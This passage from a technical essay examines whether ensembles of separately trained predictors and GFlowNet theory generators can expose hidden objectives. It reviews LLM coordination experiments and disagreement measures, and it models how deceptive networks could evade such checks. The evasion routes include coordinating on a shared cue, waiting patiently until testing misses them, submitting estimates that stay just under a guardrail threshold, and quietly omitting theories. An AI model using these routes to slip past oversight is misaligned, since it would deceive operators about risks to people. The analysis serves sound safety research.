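This is positive when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the others decide independently and each departs with probability r, then q = r⁴, so r must be above (1/11)^(1/4), or about 0.55. Everyone staying honest is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone departing, meaning that in either case no member gains by changing its choice alone.

The threshold depends on the size of the ensemble and the cost of failure:

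| Members | Cost of failed departure | Needed chance that all others join | Needed chance for each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

It also depends on how many members must depart for the plan to succeed. If three of the five are enough, each of the others needs only about a 0.14 probability of departing.

The weak point is the assumption that members decide independently. Suppose each of the five members departs half the time. If their choices are independent, the other four all join a departing member with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is too low to make departing worthwhile. If they all respond to the same cue, which appears half the time, the other four join whenever one departs. They don't need to exchange messages or even calculate, since training could give several networks the same response to the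 same cue.

If several networks depart together from the honest answer, any network that doesn't join them exposes the rest, a point Michael Cohen has made in his dispute with Abram Demski over consensus among predictors. One network without a hidden objective is enough to make the attempt fail every time. Even if all the networks have hidden objectives, they may lack that information about each other.

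How reassuring this is depends on p, the probability that a training run produces a goal-directed network. Assume that every goal-directed member would join, and consider one that decides using the true value of p. The chance that the other four are all goal-directed is p⁴. This is one in 100 million if p is 0.01, and about 6% if p is 0.5, still below the 9% threshold. If p is 1, the chance is 100%. Joint departure is therefore most plausible when every training run produces a goal-directed network.

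The counter-reply is that a patient member loses little by waiting. Suppose a member thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others would join today, and expects a clearer cue in a year to raise that chance to 95%. Departing today is worth 11 × 0.5 − 1 = 4.5, while departing in a year is worth 11 × 0.95 − 1 = 9.45 before discounting. If the member's objective discounts the future by 1% a month, the later value is still about 8.4 today, so the member would wait. At 20% a month it is only about 0.65, so the member would depart now, despite the 50% chance that at least one of the others wouldn't join. Testing would therefore tend to catch impatient members and miss patient ones.

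Waiting has its own risks for the network, because the operator may retrain or replace it in the meantime. Waiting also achieves nothing while an honest member remains in the ensemble. The danger arises if the operator removes that member, perhaps because five networks seem like a waste of money after years of agreement.

### Experiments on coordination without communication

People can often coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, random choices succeed 1% of the time, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100. In an appendix to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out that no single focal point exists if one option is much more salient to one player and a different option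 is much more salient to the other.

In one set of experiments, more than 20 language models answered questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often coordinated as well as people did. They were competitive on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice depended more on culture. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often. More reasoning did not reliably help. When one model deliberated at length, it often settled on an arbitrary rule such as choosing the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the options.

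In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and a group of people open-ended prompts, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants were rewarded for matching another participant's answer, and others for giving a different one. Copies of the same model matched 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Two players choosing letters at random would match about 4% of the time. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

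Two copies match 72% of the time, but the departure game needs all five members to match. If the pairwise rate were the same on every question, all five copies would give the same answer about 40% of the time. If some questions always produced a match and others never did, all five would match 72% of the time. Both figures are far above the 9% that makes departure worthwhile. But this is about the easiest version of the problem, because the copies have identical weights and face no penalty for failing to name the same city.

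A closer parallel is the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play this and other games once each against copies of themselves. They told each model that it was playing against the same model, and they rotated the option labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination. On their scale, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt. The commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven scored games.

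Coordination was much worse in games with two teams and four to six players in total. The exception was the threshold game, in which both teams receive a reward only if enough members of each make the required choice, much as departure succeeds only if enough predictors join. With two options, all 11 models that played scored above equilibrium, between 0.06 and 0.59. With three options, scores fell to between −0.02 and 0.24. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show how well stronger models would do.

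Copies of one model tended to make the same choice, so they did badly in a game that rewarded different choices, with several scoring below −0.5. Together with Ballestero and colleagues' result, this suggests that networks with similar training can fail to disagree even when disagreement would benefit them. That failure would make joint deception easier and weaken any scheme that rewards one network for contradicting another.

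Members of an ensemble trained with different seeds have different weights but the same data and design, so they probably fall somewhere between copies of one model and models from different developers. The most relevant test for them is zero-shot coordination, in which independently trained agents must work together without prior communication or further training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models can do this from a written description of the situation. Like the other experiments, it studies agents with an explicit task. None of these experiments tests whether networks with hidden objectives would recognise the same moment to depart from their expected behaviour.

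### Can isolated systems sustain a joint deception?

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, claims that systems with different goals cannot give the same answers if they are isolated and sufficiently diverse. The proposal would keep several superintelligent systems in separate "boxes", where they judge one another's proofs of alignment without seeing one another's verdicts. The paper compares them to students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. If a professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, honest students will agree, but liars probably won't. The protocol therefore looks for the largest group of systems that consistently agree and treats its majority verdict as the truth.

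The proof compares two rates of agreement. If two honest systems each make independent errors on 10% of yes-or-no questions, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. For any pair that includes a dishonest system, the proof assumes agreement of exactly 50%, independently on each question. Enough questions will then separate the groups. With n systems and m questions, the chance of identifying exactly the honest ones is at least

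1 − n(n − 1) × e^(−2mγ²)

where γ is how far measured agreement may stray from its expected value. For five systems, 200 questions and γ = 0.15, this is about 99.8%.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the 50% assumption. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two systems that both reverse the truth agree 100% of the time. If three of five systems do this, they form the largest consistent group and the protocol accepts their verdicts. A deceptive system could also answer 99 questions in 100 honestly and reverse its answer only on the one that matters. With the same 10% error rate otherwise, it would agree with an honest system about 81% of the time, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the 82% agreement between two honest systems.

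Shared intermediate aims give systems with different goals a focal point other than truth. The protocol assumes that every system wants to leave its box, which gives them all a reason to approve proofs that lead to release. This contradicts Negozio's argument that truth is the only focal point available because there are countless false standards of alignment and only one true one. The proposal also assumes that the systems are diverse and leaves the problem of making them so to others.

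Existing language models offer little support for the idea that networks would agree only at chance level. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate how often the models share a fault, because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two perfect forecasters who both give a 30% chance to an event that happens will both be off by 0.7. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Ballestero and colleagues cite this research as evidence that models' mistakes are highly correlated. These mistakes involved no attempt to deceive, so they show that separate systems can be wrong in the same way without coordinating.

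The protocol also assumes that the boxes are isolated. Negozio does not cover how to engineer them, including defences against leaks through electromagnetic, acoustic or thermal signals.

The tyre question does show why it is useful to ask questions with many possible false answers. A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.05 effectively leaves only one false answer for a harmful action, which is that the risk is low enough. Five predictors can get the action past it with estimates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, without coordinating on an exact number, and the spread would look like ordinary error. It would be harder for them to invent the same account of why the risk is low, or to keep 50 related probabilities consistent with one another and with the same false story.

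## How is disagreement measured, and what do ensembles do in practice?

To compare networks, an operator needs a way to train them and a measure of how much their answers differ. Researchers developed both to measure uncertainty, so that people would know when to distrust a network's prediction. Their experiments study ordinary error and uncertainty, and none tests for hidden objectives, but they show what kinds of fault a comparison tends to catch and how many it misses.

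### The deep-ensemble recipe

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, which means that a network gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The logarithmic loss that most classifiers train on is one.
2. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
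3. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, shuffled into its own random order. The networks don't interact, so a developer can train them all at the same time.
4. Average the networks' probabilities, with equal weights:

p(answer | question) = (1/M) × Σ pₘ(answer | question)

The recipe's optional adversarial training step, which adds inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, helped on only some datasets. Bagging, a traditional technique that trains each network on its own random resample of the data, made the results worse. A resample as large as the original dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from.

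On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ensemble's top answer was wrong 22.2% of the time with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Such gains shrink quickly as networks are added, while the computation required grows in proportion to their number. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still gives five as the common choice.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The averaged prediction became less certain as they added networks, as it should when no available answer is right. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so training them separately had not stopped them from confidently making the same mistake.

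### Four measures of disagreement

Suppose the five predictors at the water plant put the probability of harm at 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.02.

The simplest measure is how often two networks' top answers differ. Over N questions, the rate is

(1/N) × (number of questions on which the top answers differ)

On the water-plant question, all five predictors assign a higher probability to "no harm" than to "harm", so the rate is zero for every pair. The measure depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls. The guardrail's threshold of 0.05 would be more useful here, since four of the ten pairs differ at that threshold.

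The entropy gap uses the probabilities themselves. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and for a yes-or-no question it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, at p = 0.5. The entropy gap is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The average prediction here is 0.244, so the gap is

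H(0.244) − [4 × H(0.30) + H(0.02)] / 5 = 0.556 − 0.508 ≈ 0.047

Papers also call this quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence or BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). It is zero if all members give the same prediction, even if that prediction is uncertain.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two predictions directly. It is the extra logarithmic loss that one should expect from using q when the true probability is p:

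KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

KL divergence depends on the order of the two predictions. KL(0.30 ‖ 0.02) is 0.577, while KL(0.02 ‖ 0.30) is 0.276. The average over all 20 ordered pairs of predictors is lower, at 0.170, because 12 of the pairs match exactly and contribute zero.

Finally, the log-odds gap is the difference between the highest and lowest log-odds in the ensemble:

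ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.02/0.98) = −0.85 + 3.89 = 3.04

This means that the odds of harm according to the four predictors are 21 times the odds according to the fifth. Here is how the measures compare on this ensemble and three others:

| Predictions | Entropy gap | Average KL | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.30, one at 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.170 | 3.04 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.044 | 0.115 | 1.53 |
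| Nineteen at 0.30, one at 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 3.04 |
| Four at 0.01, one at 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0091 | 4.62 |

The entropy gap hardly distinguishes one extreme outlier from general scatter, as the top two rows show. Adding more members that agree with the majority further reduces the outlier's effect on the gap, even though the outlier is just as far from the others as before. The last row is the most worrying for a guardrail against rare disasters. If the guardrail blocks actions with a risk above 0.001, the outlier lets through an action that the other four would block. Yet the entropy gap is 28 times smaller than in the top row, because a change from 0.01 to 0.0001 is small in absolute terms. The log-odds gap rises because it depends on the ratio.

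The log-odds gap also has weaknesses. It uses only the two most extreme members, so it tends to grow with the size of the ensemble even if nothing is wrong. Predictions of 0.0001 and 0.000001 give a gap of 4.6, though both risks may be too small to matter. The gap is infinite if any member predicts exactly 0 while another doesn't. An operator would need to know how large the gap usually is among sound predictors before treating it as an alarm.

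### Ensembles on unfamiliar data

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether several kinds of network stay calibrated when the data change. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and ran similar tests on text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the data moved further from the training set. Ensembles of ten networks performed best on the changed data by most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. One common fix, rescaling a network's probabilities until they are calibrated on familiar data, worked well on such data but poorly on heavily distorted data.

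In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why ensembles work so well when their members differ only in random seed. They saved copies of image classifiers during training and compared their answers. Copies from the same run mostly labelled images alike, even when their weights were far apart. Separate runs reached similar accuracy but labelled many images differently. On a kind of image the networks had not trained on, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for copies from one run. Small random changes to a finished network's weights also left its answers close to the original ones.

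Starting weights mattered more than data order. The emergent-misalignment runs shared their pretrained weights, so this adds to the suspicion that they understate how much separately trained networks differ. However, image labels are weak evidence about goals.

### Estimating error from disagreement

If two networks often disagree, at least one must often be wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two image classifiers disagree is also close to each one's error rate. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%. Measuring disagreement requires no correct labels, so a developer can use it to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled images.

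The explanation is calibration across training runs. Take all the yes-or-no questions to which 80% of runs answer yes, and suppose that yes is in fact correct for 80% of them. Two random runs disagree on such a question with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

A single run is wrong when it answers yes and the truth is no, or the reverse. The probability of this is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same holds for any other percentage, so the two rates match overall.

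This result implies that the networks share many of their mistakes, which comparing them cannot reveal. On a yes-or-no question, every disagreement contains exactly one mistake. If two networks are each wrong on 32 questions in 100 and disagree on 32, the disagreements account for only 32 of their 64 mistakes. The other 32 mistakes fall on 16 questions where both networks give the same wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers chose among ten labels, so two wrong answers could also differ. Even so, Fort and colleagues' formula for networks with unrelated mistakes gives a disagreement rate of about 55% at that level of accuracy, far above the observed 30.7%.

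A shared hidden objective would violate the calibration assumption. If the objective made every run answer yes to a question whose true answer is no, the runs would never disagree on it, and the estimated error on that question would be zero. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise the broader objection that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was meant to do without. In their tests across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the relationship between disagreement and error held for many combinations of training and test data, but not all.

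### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single networks large enough to be equally accurate on familiar images. The single networks were also about as accurate and well calibrated on unfamiliar images. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and one larger network each improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between the improvements. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the width of their networks and found no benefit on moderately or heavily distorted images. The results may differ because Abe and colleagues matched the networks' accuracy, and doubling the width doesn't guarantee a match.

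Abe and colleagues also examined what disagreement adds to the members' own uncertainty. Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but their average uncertainty also rose. Among images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same whether or not the images were familiar. The researchers therefore warn against treating disagreement as a reliable measure of gaps in a network's knowledge, or members as samples from the true posterior.

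This is a good argument for training one larger network if a developer wants accurate, suitably cautious predictions. It is a much weaker argument if the goal is to detect hidden objectives, because there would be no separately trained network to compare answers with.

### Language models that differ only in their seeds

The most direct evidence on seeds in language models comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They used several families of models whose developers had trained each size from more than one seed, and measured how far the predictions of the next piece of text differed. Their analysis splits the average member's avoidable loss in two:

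avoidable loss of a member = disagreement + avoidable loss of the ensemble

Avoidable loss is the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would not have. Suppose the members' avoidable loss averages 0.10, and combining their predictions lowers it to 0.07. Disagreement then accounts for 0.03. Comparing the members can't reveal the remaining 0.07, which includes any mistakes they all make because they are too small.

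Disagreement falls slowly as models grow. In the families that varied only the random seed, making the models ten times larger reduced it by roughly 27% to 37%. The error that comparing models missed fell faster. In one family trained on web text, the same increase in size reduced disagreement by about 31% and the missed error by about 42%, so the comparison detected a larger share of the error. The 42% figure depends on an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows exactly. In a separate set of small models that the researchers trained themselves, more training data had little effect on disagreement after an early stage.

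These findings partly address the worry that seeds stop mattering in large networks. As networks grow, predictions from different seeds become more alike but don't quickly become identical. Sound members will therefore still disagree to some extent, and the effects of a hidden objective have to be distinguished from that normal disagreement. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs, so the normal level depends on the subject.

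### Scoring free-text answers

Most language models answer in sentences, and two sentences can differ in every word but mean the same thing. Semantic entropy handles this by comparing meanings. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, describes the steps:

1. Ask the model the same question K times.
2. Use another model to judge which answers imply each other, and put those answers in the same cluster.
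3. Let pₖ be the share of answers in cluster k, and compute −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

If ten answers fall into clusters of seven, two and one by meaning, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero. Other scores don't require deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reviews several of these, including EigenScore, which represents each answer as a list of numbers and measures how widely the lists spread out.

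These methods usually sample a single model repeatedly, so they miss errors that the model makes every time. *BEACON* (2026) reports that, on its own benchmark, semantic entropy alone ranked a false answer above a true one only 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A combination of 31 signals reached 82.5%. The paper promotes that combination, so the comparison may somewhat exaggerate its advantage, but semantic entropy would fail on any benchmark if the model kept repeating the same false answer.

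Comparing different models can catch some of these errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, score an answer by

(average similarity among a model's own answers) − (average similarity between its answers and other models' answers)

If a model gives the same wrong name every time, its answers have a similarity of 1 with each other. If their average similarity to other models' answers is 0.3, the score is 0.7. A model that is merely inconsistent gets a low score, because its answers don't resemble each other much either.

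Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion weights each, deliberately chosen from different developers. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones had significantly higher scores than the right ones. Adding the score to the model's own inconsistency also worked better than using inconsistency alone, even with the same total number of answers. It was most useful for questions with one correct answer, which is encouraging for predictors. But they warn that the score can be too low if the models are nearly identical, and ensemble members that share a design and a dataset may be closer to that case.

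A similarity score can also miss an important difference. Two long explanations of whether a chemical dose is safe might differ only by the word "not" in one sentence. It is therefore safer for a guardrail to compare the probability that each member assigns to a precisely worded statement.

### Mistakes that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another. These rates were about double the baselines or higher. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

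Such rates can overstate the problem because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions, including 12 that both miss, and give the same wrong answer to nine of those 12. They agree on 75% of the questions that both get wrong, but on only 32% (nine of 28) of those that at least one gets wrong. The lower figure is closer to how often a mistake would produce no visible disagreement, which is what an operator wants to know. Both calculations require the correct answers, so they can be used to evaluate an ensemble but not to flag mistakes when the answers are unknown.

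Some patterns in models' answers reflect neither knowledge nor goals. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a model that answered "A" to 81% of multiple-choice questions. If such a model joined an ensemble, its errors would lean the same way across many questions, as errors that served a hidden objective might. Shuffling the options would expose the bias toward "A", so an operator should do that before suspecting a hidden objective.

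Shared mistakes harm voting more than comparison. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about one question in seven the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer. An operator who looked for any dissent would have noticed nearly all the questions that the vote got wrong, but also many that it got right.

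## How can normal variety in generated theories be told apart from disagreement between generators?

Unlike two predictors, two generators can give different answers to the same question and both be correct. At the water plant, where theory A has a posterior probability of 0.6 and theory B has 0.4, a correct generator proposes A on 60% of draws and B on 40%. If an operator asks two correct generators for one theory each, the theories will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, which is as often as two draws from the same generator will differ.

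Normal variety in generated theories, called posterior spread, arises because the data fit more than one theory. Two generators can therefore propose different theories without either being faulty. The operator can detect a fault only by comparing the generators' distributions, meaning how often each one proposes each theory.

### How a generator learns to sample theories

One way to train a theory generator is as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object in steps. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) applies the method to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. The network adds one link at a time and never creates a loop. Each finished theory x has a score R(x), which is its prior multiplied by the probability it gives the data. The scores do not add up to one, and there are too many theories to sum them all. The network must therefore learn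 to sample in proportion to the scores without knowing their total. A common method, trajectory balance, trains a forward policy, which gives the probability of each next step, and a number Z, which estimates the total score. It also uses a backward policy, which gives the probability of each way of having reached a partly built theory. For every route to a theory x, training tries to make these two sides equal:

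Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of backward probabilities)

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Suppose theories A and B have scores of 6 and 4, and each takes one step to build, so the backward probabilities are 1. With Z = 10, a forward probability of 0.6 for A gives 10 × 0.6 = 6, and the loss is zero. If the forward probability were 0.5, the loss would be [ln(5/6)]² ≈ 0.033, and training would push the probability up.

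When a theory can be built by several routes, the backward policy decides how to divide its score among them. A graph with two links, for example, can start with either one. Any division is valid, so two correct generators may build the same theories by different routes. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), which introduced GFlowNets, a network moving on a grid stopped at each square with almost exactly the right frequency over 30,000 draws, although it used the routes to one square unevenly. An operator should therefore compare finished theories, not the steps that led to them. Giving every generator the same backward policy also solves the problem, because they then all have the same optimal forward policy (*Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2025).

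### Spread within and between generators

The law of total variance separates posterior spread from disagreement. If an operator pools equal numbers of draws from several generators, then

total variance = average variance within a generator + variance of the generators' averages

Let a draw count as 1 if it gives theory A and 0 otherwise. A generator that proposes A with probability p has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Here are two pairs of generators:

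| How often each proposes theory A | Within-generator variance | Between-generator variance | Between, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 58% | 0.2418 | 0.0001 | 0.04% |
| 60% and 90% | 0.1650 | 0.0225 | 12% |

Even in the bottom row, most of the variance lies within the generators, but the disagreement between them has serious consequences. The risks under the two theories are 0.02 and 0.72, so a predictor that learned from the 60% generator would give the correct estimate of 0.30. One that learned from the 58% generator would give 0.314, and one that learned from the 90% generator would give only 0.09.

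Low within-generator variance can be a sign of a fault. If five generators always proposed A, the variance within and between them would be zero, but a correct generator has a within-generator variance of 0.24. The operator usually doesn't know the correct figure, so this fault can go unnoticed.

Sampling adds noise of its own. In 20 draws, the share of A from a 60% generator typically strays from 60% by about 11 percentage points, so two identical generators can easily appear to differ. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, an operator needs roughly this many draws from each generator:

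n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Separating 60% from 90% takes about 30 draws from each generator, but separating 60% from 58% takes about 9,500. The larger test would rarely be worth running. Training is never perfect, so any two generators will differ detectably after enough draws, and a two-point gap barely changes the estimated risk.

### Rare theories

Suppose theory C has a posterior probability of 1% and implies a 0.9 chance that an action leads to disaster, while every other theory implies a chance of 0.0001. The correct risk is about 0.009. If a generator never proposes C, the estimated risk would be 0.0001, and a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 0.001 would allow this one.

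A correct generator would leave C out of 300 draws with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Its absence is therefore fairly good evidence of a fault, but only if the operator was already looking for C. If the posterior contains 100 theories with a probability of 1% each, a correct generator will miss about five of them in 300 draws, and another correct generator will probably miss a different five. An operator who searches both sets for omissions will therefore almost always find some, even when neither generator is faulty.

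Rarer theories require more draws. If a theory has a probability of 0.1%, it takes 3,000 draws for its absence to be equally surprising. Partial suppression is even harder to detect. Distinguishing a generator that proposes C 1% of the time from one that proposes it 0.5% of the time takes about 4,700 draws from each.

### Asking every generator about the same theories

In a stronger test, the operator writes one list of theories and calculates how likely each generator is to produce each one, without having to wait for a rare theory to appear. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, describe how to do this for a GFlowNet. A theory's probability is found by multiplying the forward probabilities along each route to it, then adding the results for all routes. A graph with ten links may have up to 10! ≈ 3.6 million routes, so for graphs like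 this they sample routes from the backward policy and average the ratio of forward to backward probability.

Suppose a generator gives theory A a probability of 0.6 and theory C a probability of 0.00001. A's score is 60 times C's, but its probability is 60,000 times C's. The test therefore shows that C is a thousand times too rare relative to A, whereas 300 draws would only show that C did not appear. The test also uses the same step probabilities that produce the draws, so a generator cannot pass it with one distribution and then sample from another.

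da Silva and colleagues turn this into an overall measure of error:

1. Choose a random subset of the possible objects.
2. Rescale the generator's probabilities so that they add up to one over the subset, and do the same with the scores.
3. Add up the absolute differences and halve the total.
4. Average the result over many subsets.

If every subset of the chosen size can be selected, the average is zero only if the generator samples correctly. The average had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.99 on one task and 0.90 on another, and was up to 1,000 times faster to calculate than the true error. *Signal from Structure* (2026) uses the same measure to test GFlowNets that learn distributions over graphs.

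Cruder measures can mislead badly. da Silva and colleagues tested versions of two published methods whose training objective has no unique solution. These versions found far more high-scoring objects than a sound GFlowNet and scored 100% on a popular accuracy measure, compared with 81% to 97% for the sound one. But they sampled from the wrong distribution, and their results varied widely between runs. Generators of this kind could disagree because of the training objective alone.

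The subset test checks a generator against the scores, so it can find faults that comparing generators would miss. For example, da Silva and colleagues show that a common type of graph network cannot distinguish some changes to a graph. In one experiment, two graphs had scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but the network could only learn to choose them equally often, so every seed would give the same wrong answer.

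Separate generators are still useful for writing the list, because the operator can only check theories that are on it. If one generator in five proposes C, the operator can add C to the list and discover that the other four would almost never propose it. The list can also include theories that human scientists have already proposed.

The test is only as reliable as the scores. Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect that, for large problems, the predictor itself may have to estimate how well each theory fits the data. If it underestimates C's fit, C's score will be too low and every generator trained on that score will omit C. This can happen without a hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, just as quantum physics is of little direct use for predicting how a large molecule behaves. Training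 each generator with a different predictor would make a shared omission less likely but would not rule it out.

### Different wording, same theory

When theories are written in ordinary language, generators can also appear to disagree because they word the same theory differently. If one generator proposes "cold makes the valve stick" 60% of the time and another proposes "the valve jams at low temperatures" equally often, the two agree. A comparison of the texts would find complete disagreement.

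The operator should therefore group theories by meaning, as semantic entropy does with answers, and add up the probabilities in each group. This is simple for theories that have appeared in draws but harder with a shared list, because a list that contains only two of a theory's eight equally likely wordings accounts for only a quarter of its probability. Causal graphs reduce the problem, since a graph is the same whatever order its links were added in, but two generators might still give the same variable different names.

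Grouping can also combine theories that differ in substance. "Pump failures cause low pressure" and "low pressure causes pump failures" may fit past records equally well, but they make different predictions about whether replacing the pump would restore the pressure. Two theories belong in the same group only if they imply nearly the same answers to a wide range of questions, including questions about what would happen if someone intervened.

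### Selective omission and missed modes

A generator with a hidden objective could probably steer most easily by leaving out theories. People could read an invented theory, and it would score low if it fitted the data badly, but an omitted theory leaves nothing to inspect. One omission also lowers every risk estimate that depends on the missing theory, which produces the kind of coordinated error that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for serious harm.

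The loss covers only the theories that come up in training, so an implausible theory raises the loss each time the generator proposes it, but omitting a plausible theory may not raise it at all. In the example where A has a score of 6 and B has a score of 4, a generator that always proposes A can set Z to 6. Z times the probability of A then equals A's score (6 × 1 = 6), and the loss on the generator's own draws is zero, just as it is for a correct generator with Z = 10. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a generator with zero loss on its own draws has the right scores for the theories it covers but provides no information about the rest.

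The usual guarantee of correct sampling assumes a minimal loss over all possible routes, as Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) gives a bound for imperfect training, in which the sampling error depends on the square root of the loss and on how well training covered the possibilities. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a generator hasn't omitted a theory. Comparing Z across generators is an easy additional check, since a generator with Z = 6 has found only 60% of the score that one with Z = 10 has. But omitting a theory with a probability of 1% would lower Z by only 1%, which could easily be mistaken for training error.

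Omission can also be innocent if training never reached a mode, or region of high-scoring theories. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this with a chain of states in which only the first and last have high scores. At each state, the network either stops or moves on. If an untrained network chooses evenly, it will reach the end of a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts, and until it does, nothing in its training shows that the last state is valuable. Dall'Antonia and colleagues explain that the problem persists because, once the network fits the easy regions, the remaining learning signal is the loss in the hard regions multiplied by the small probability of visiting them.

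Bengio and colleagues regard missed modes as unavoidable with finite computation. They partly address this by supplying the generator with all existing human theories, which prevents it from neglecting a known theory but doesn't help it find an unknown one.

The theories a generator omits may help show whether it is steering the results or exploring poorly. A generator that explores poorly should mainly miss theories that are long or unlike those it has already found, whatever they predict. One with a hidden objective might omit short, easily reached theories that all predict harm from the same action. An operator could match each missing theory with a found one of similar length and score, then check whether the missing theories predict more harm. The result would not be conclusive. Accidents often require several things to go wrong at once, so theories that predict them may be longer and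 harder to find.

### How much do independently trained generators agree?

Most of the available measurements come from grids and design problems. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far used these methods only for short theories in specific fields, with networks much smaller than the largest AI systems.

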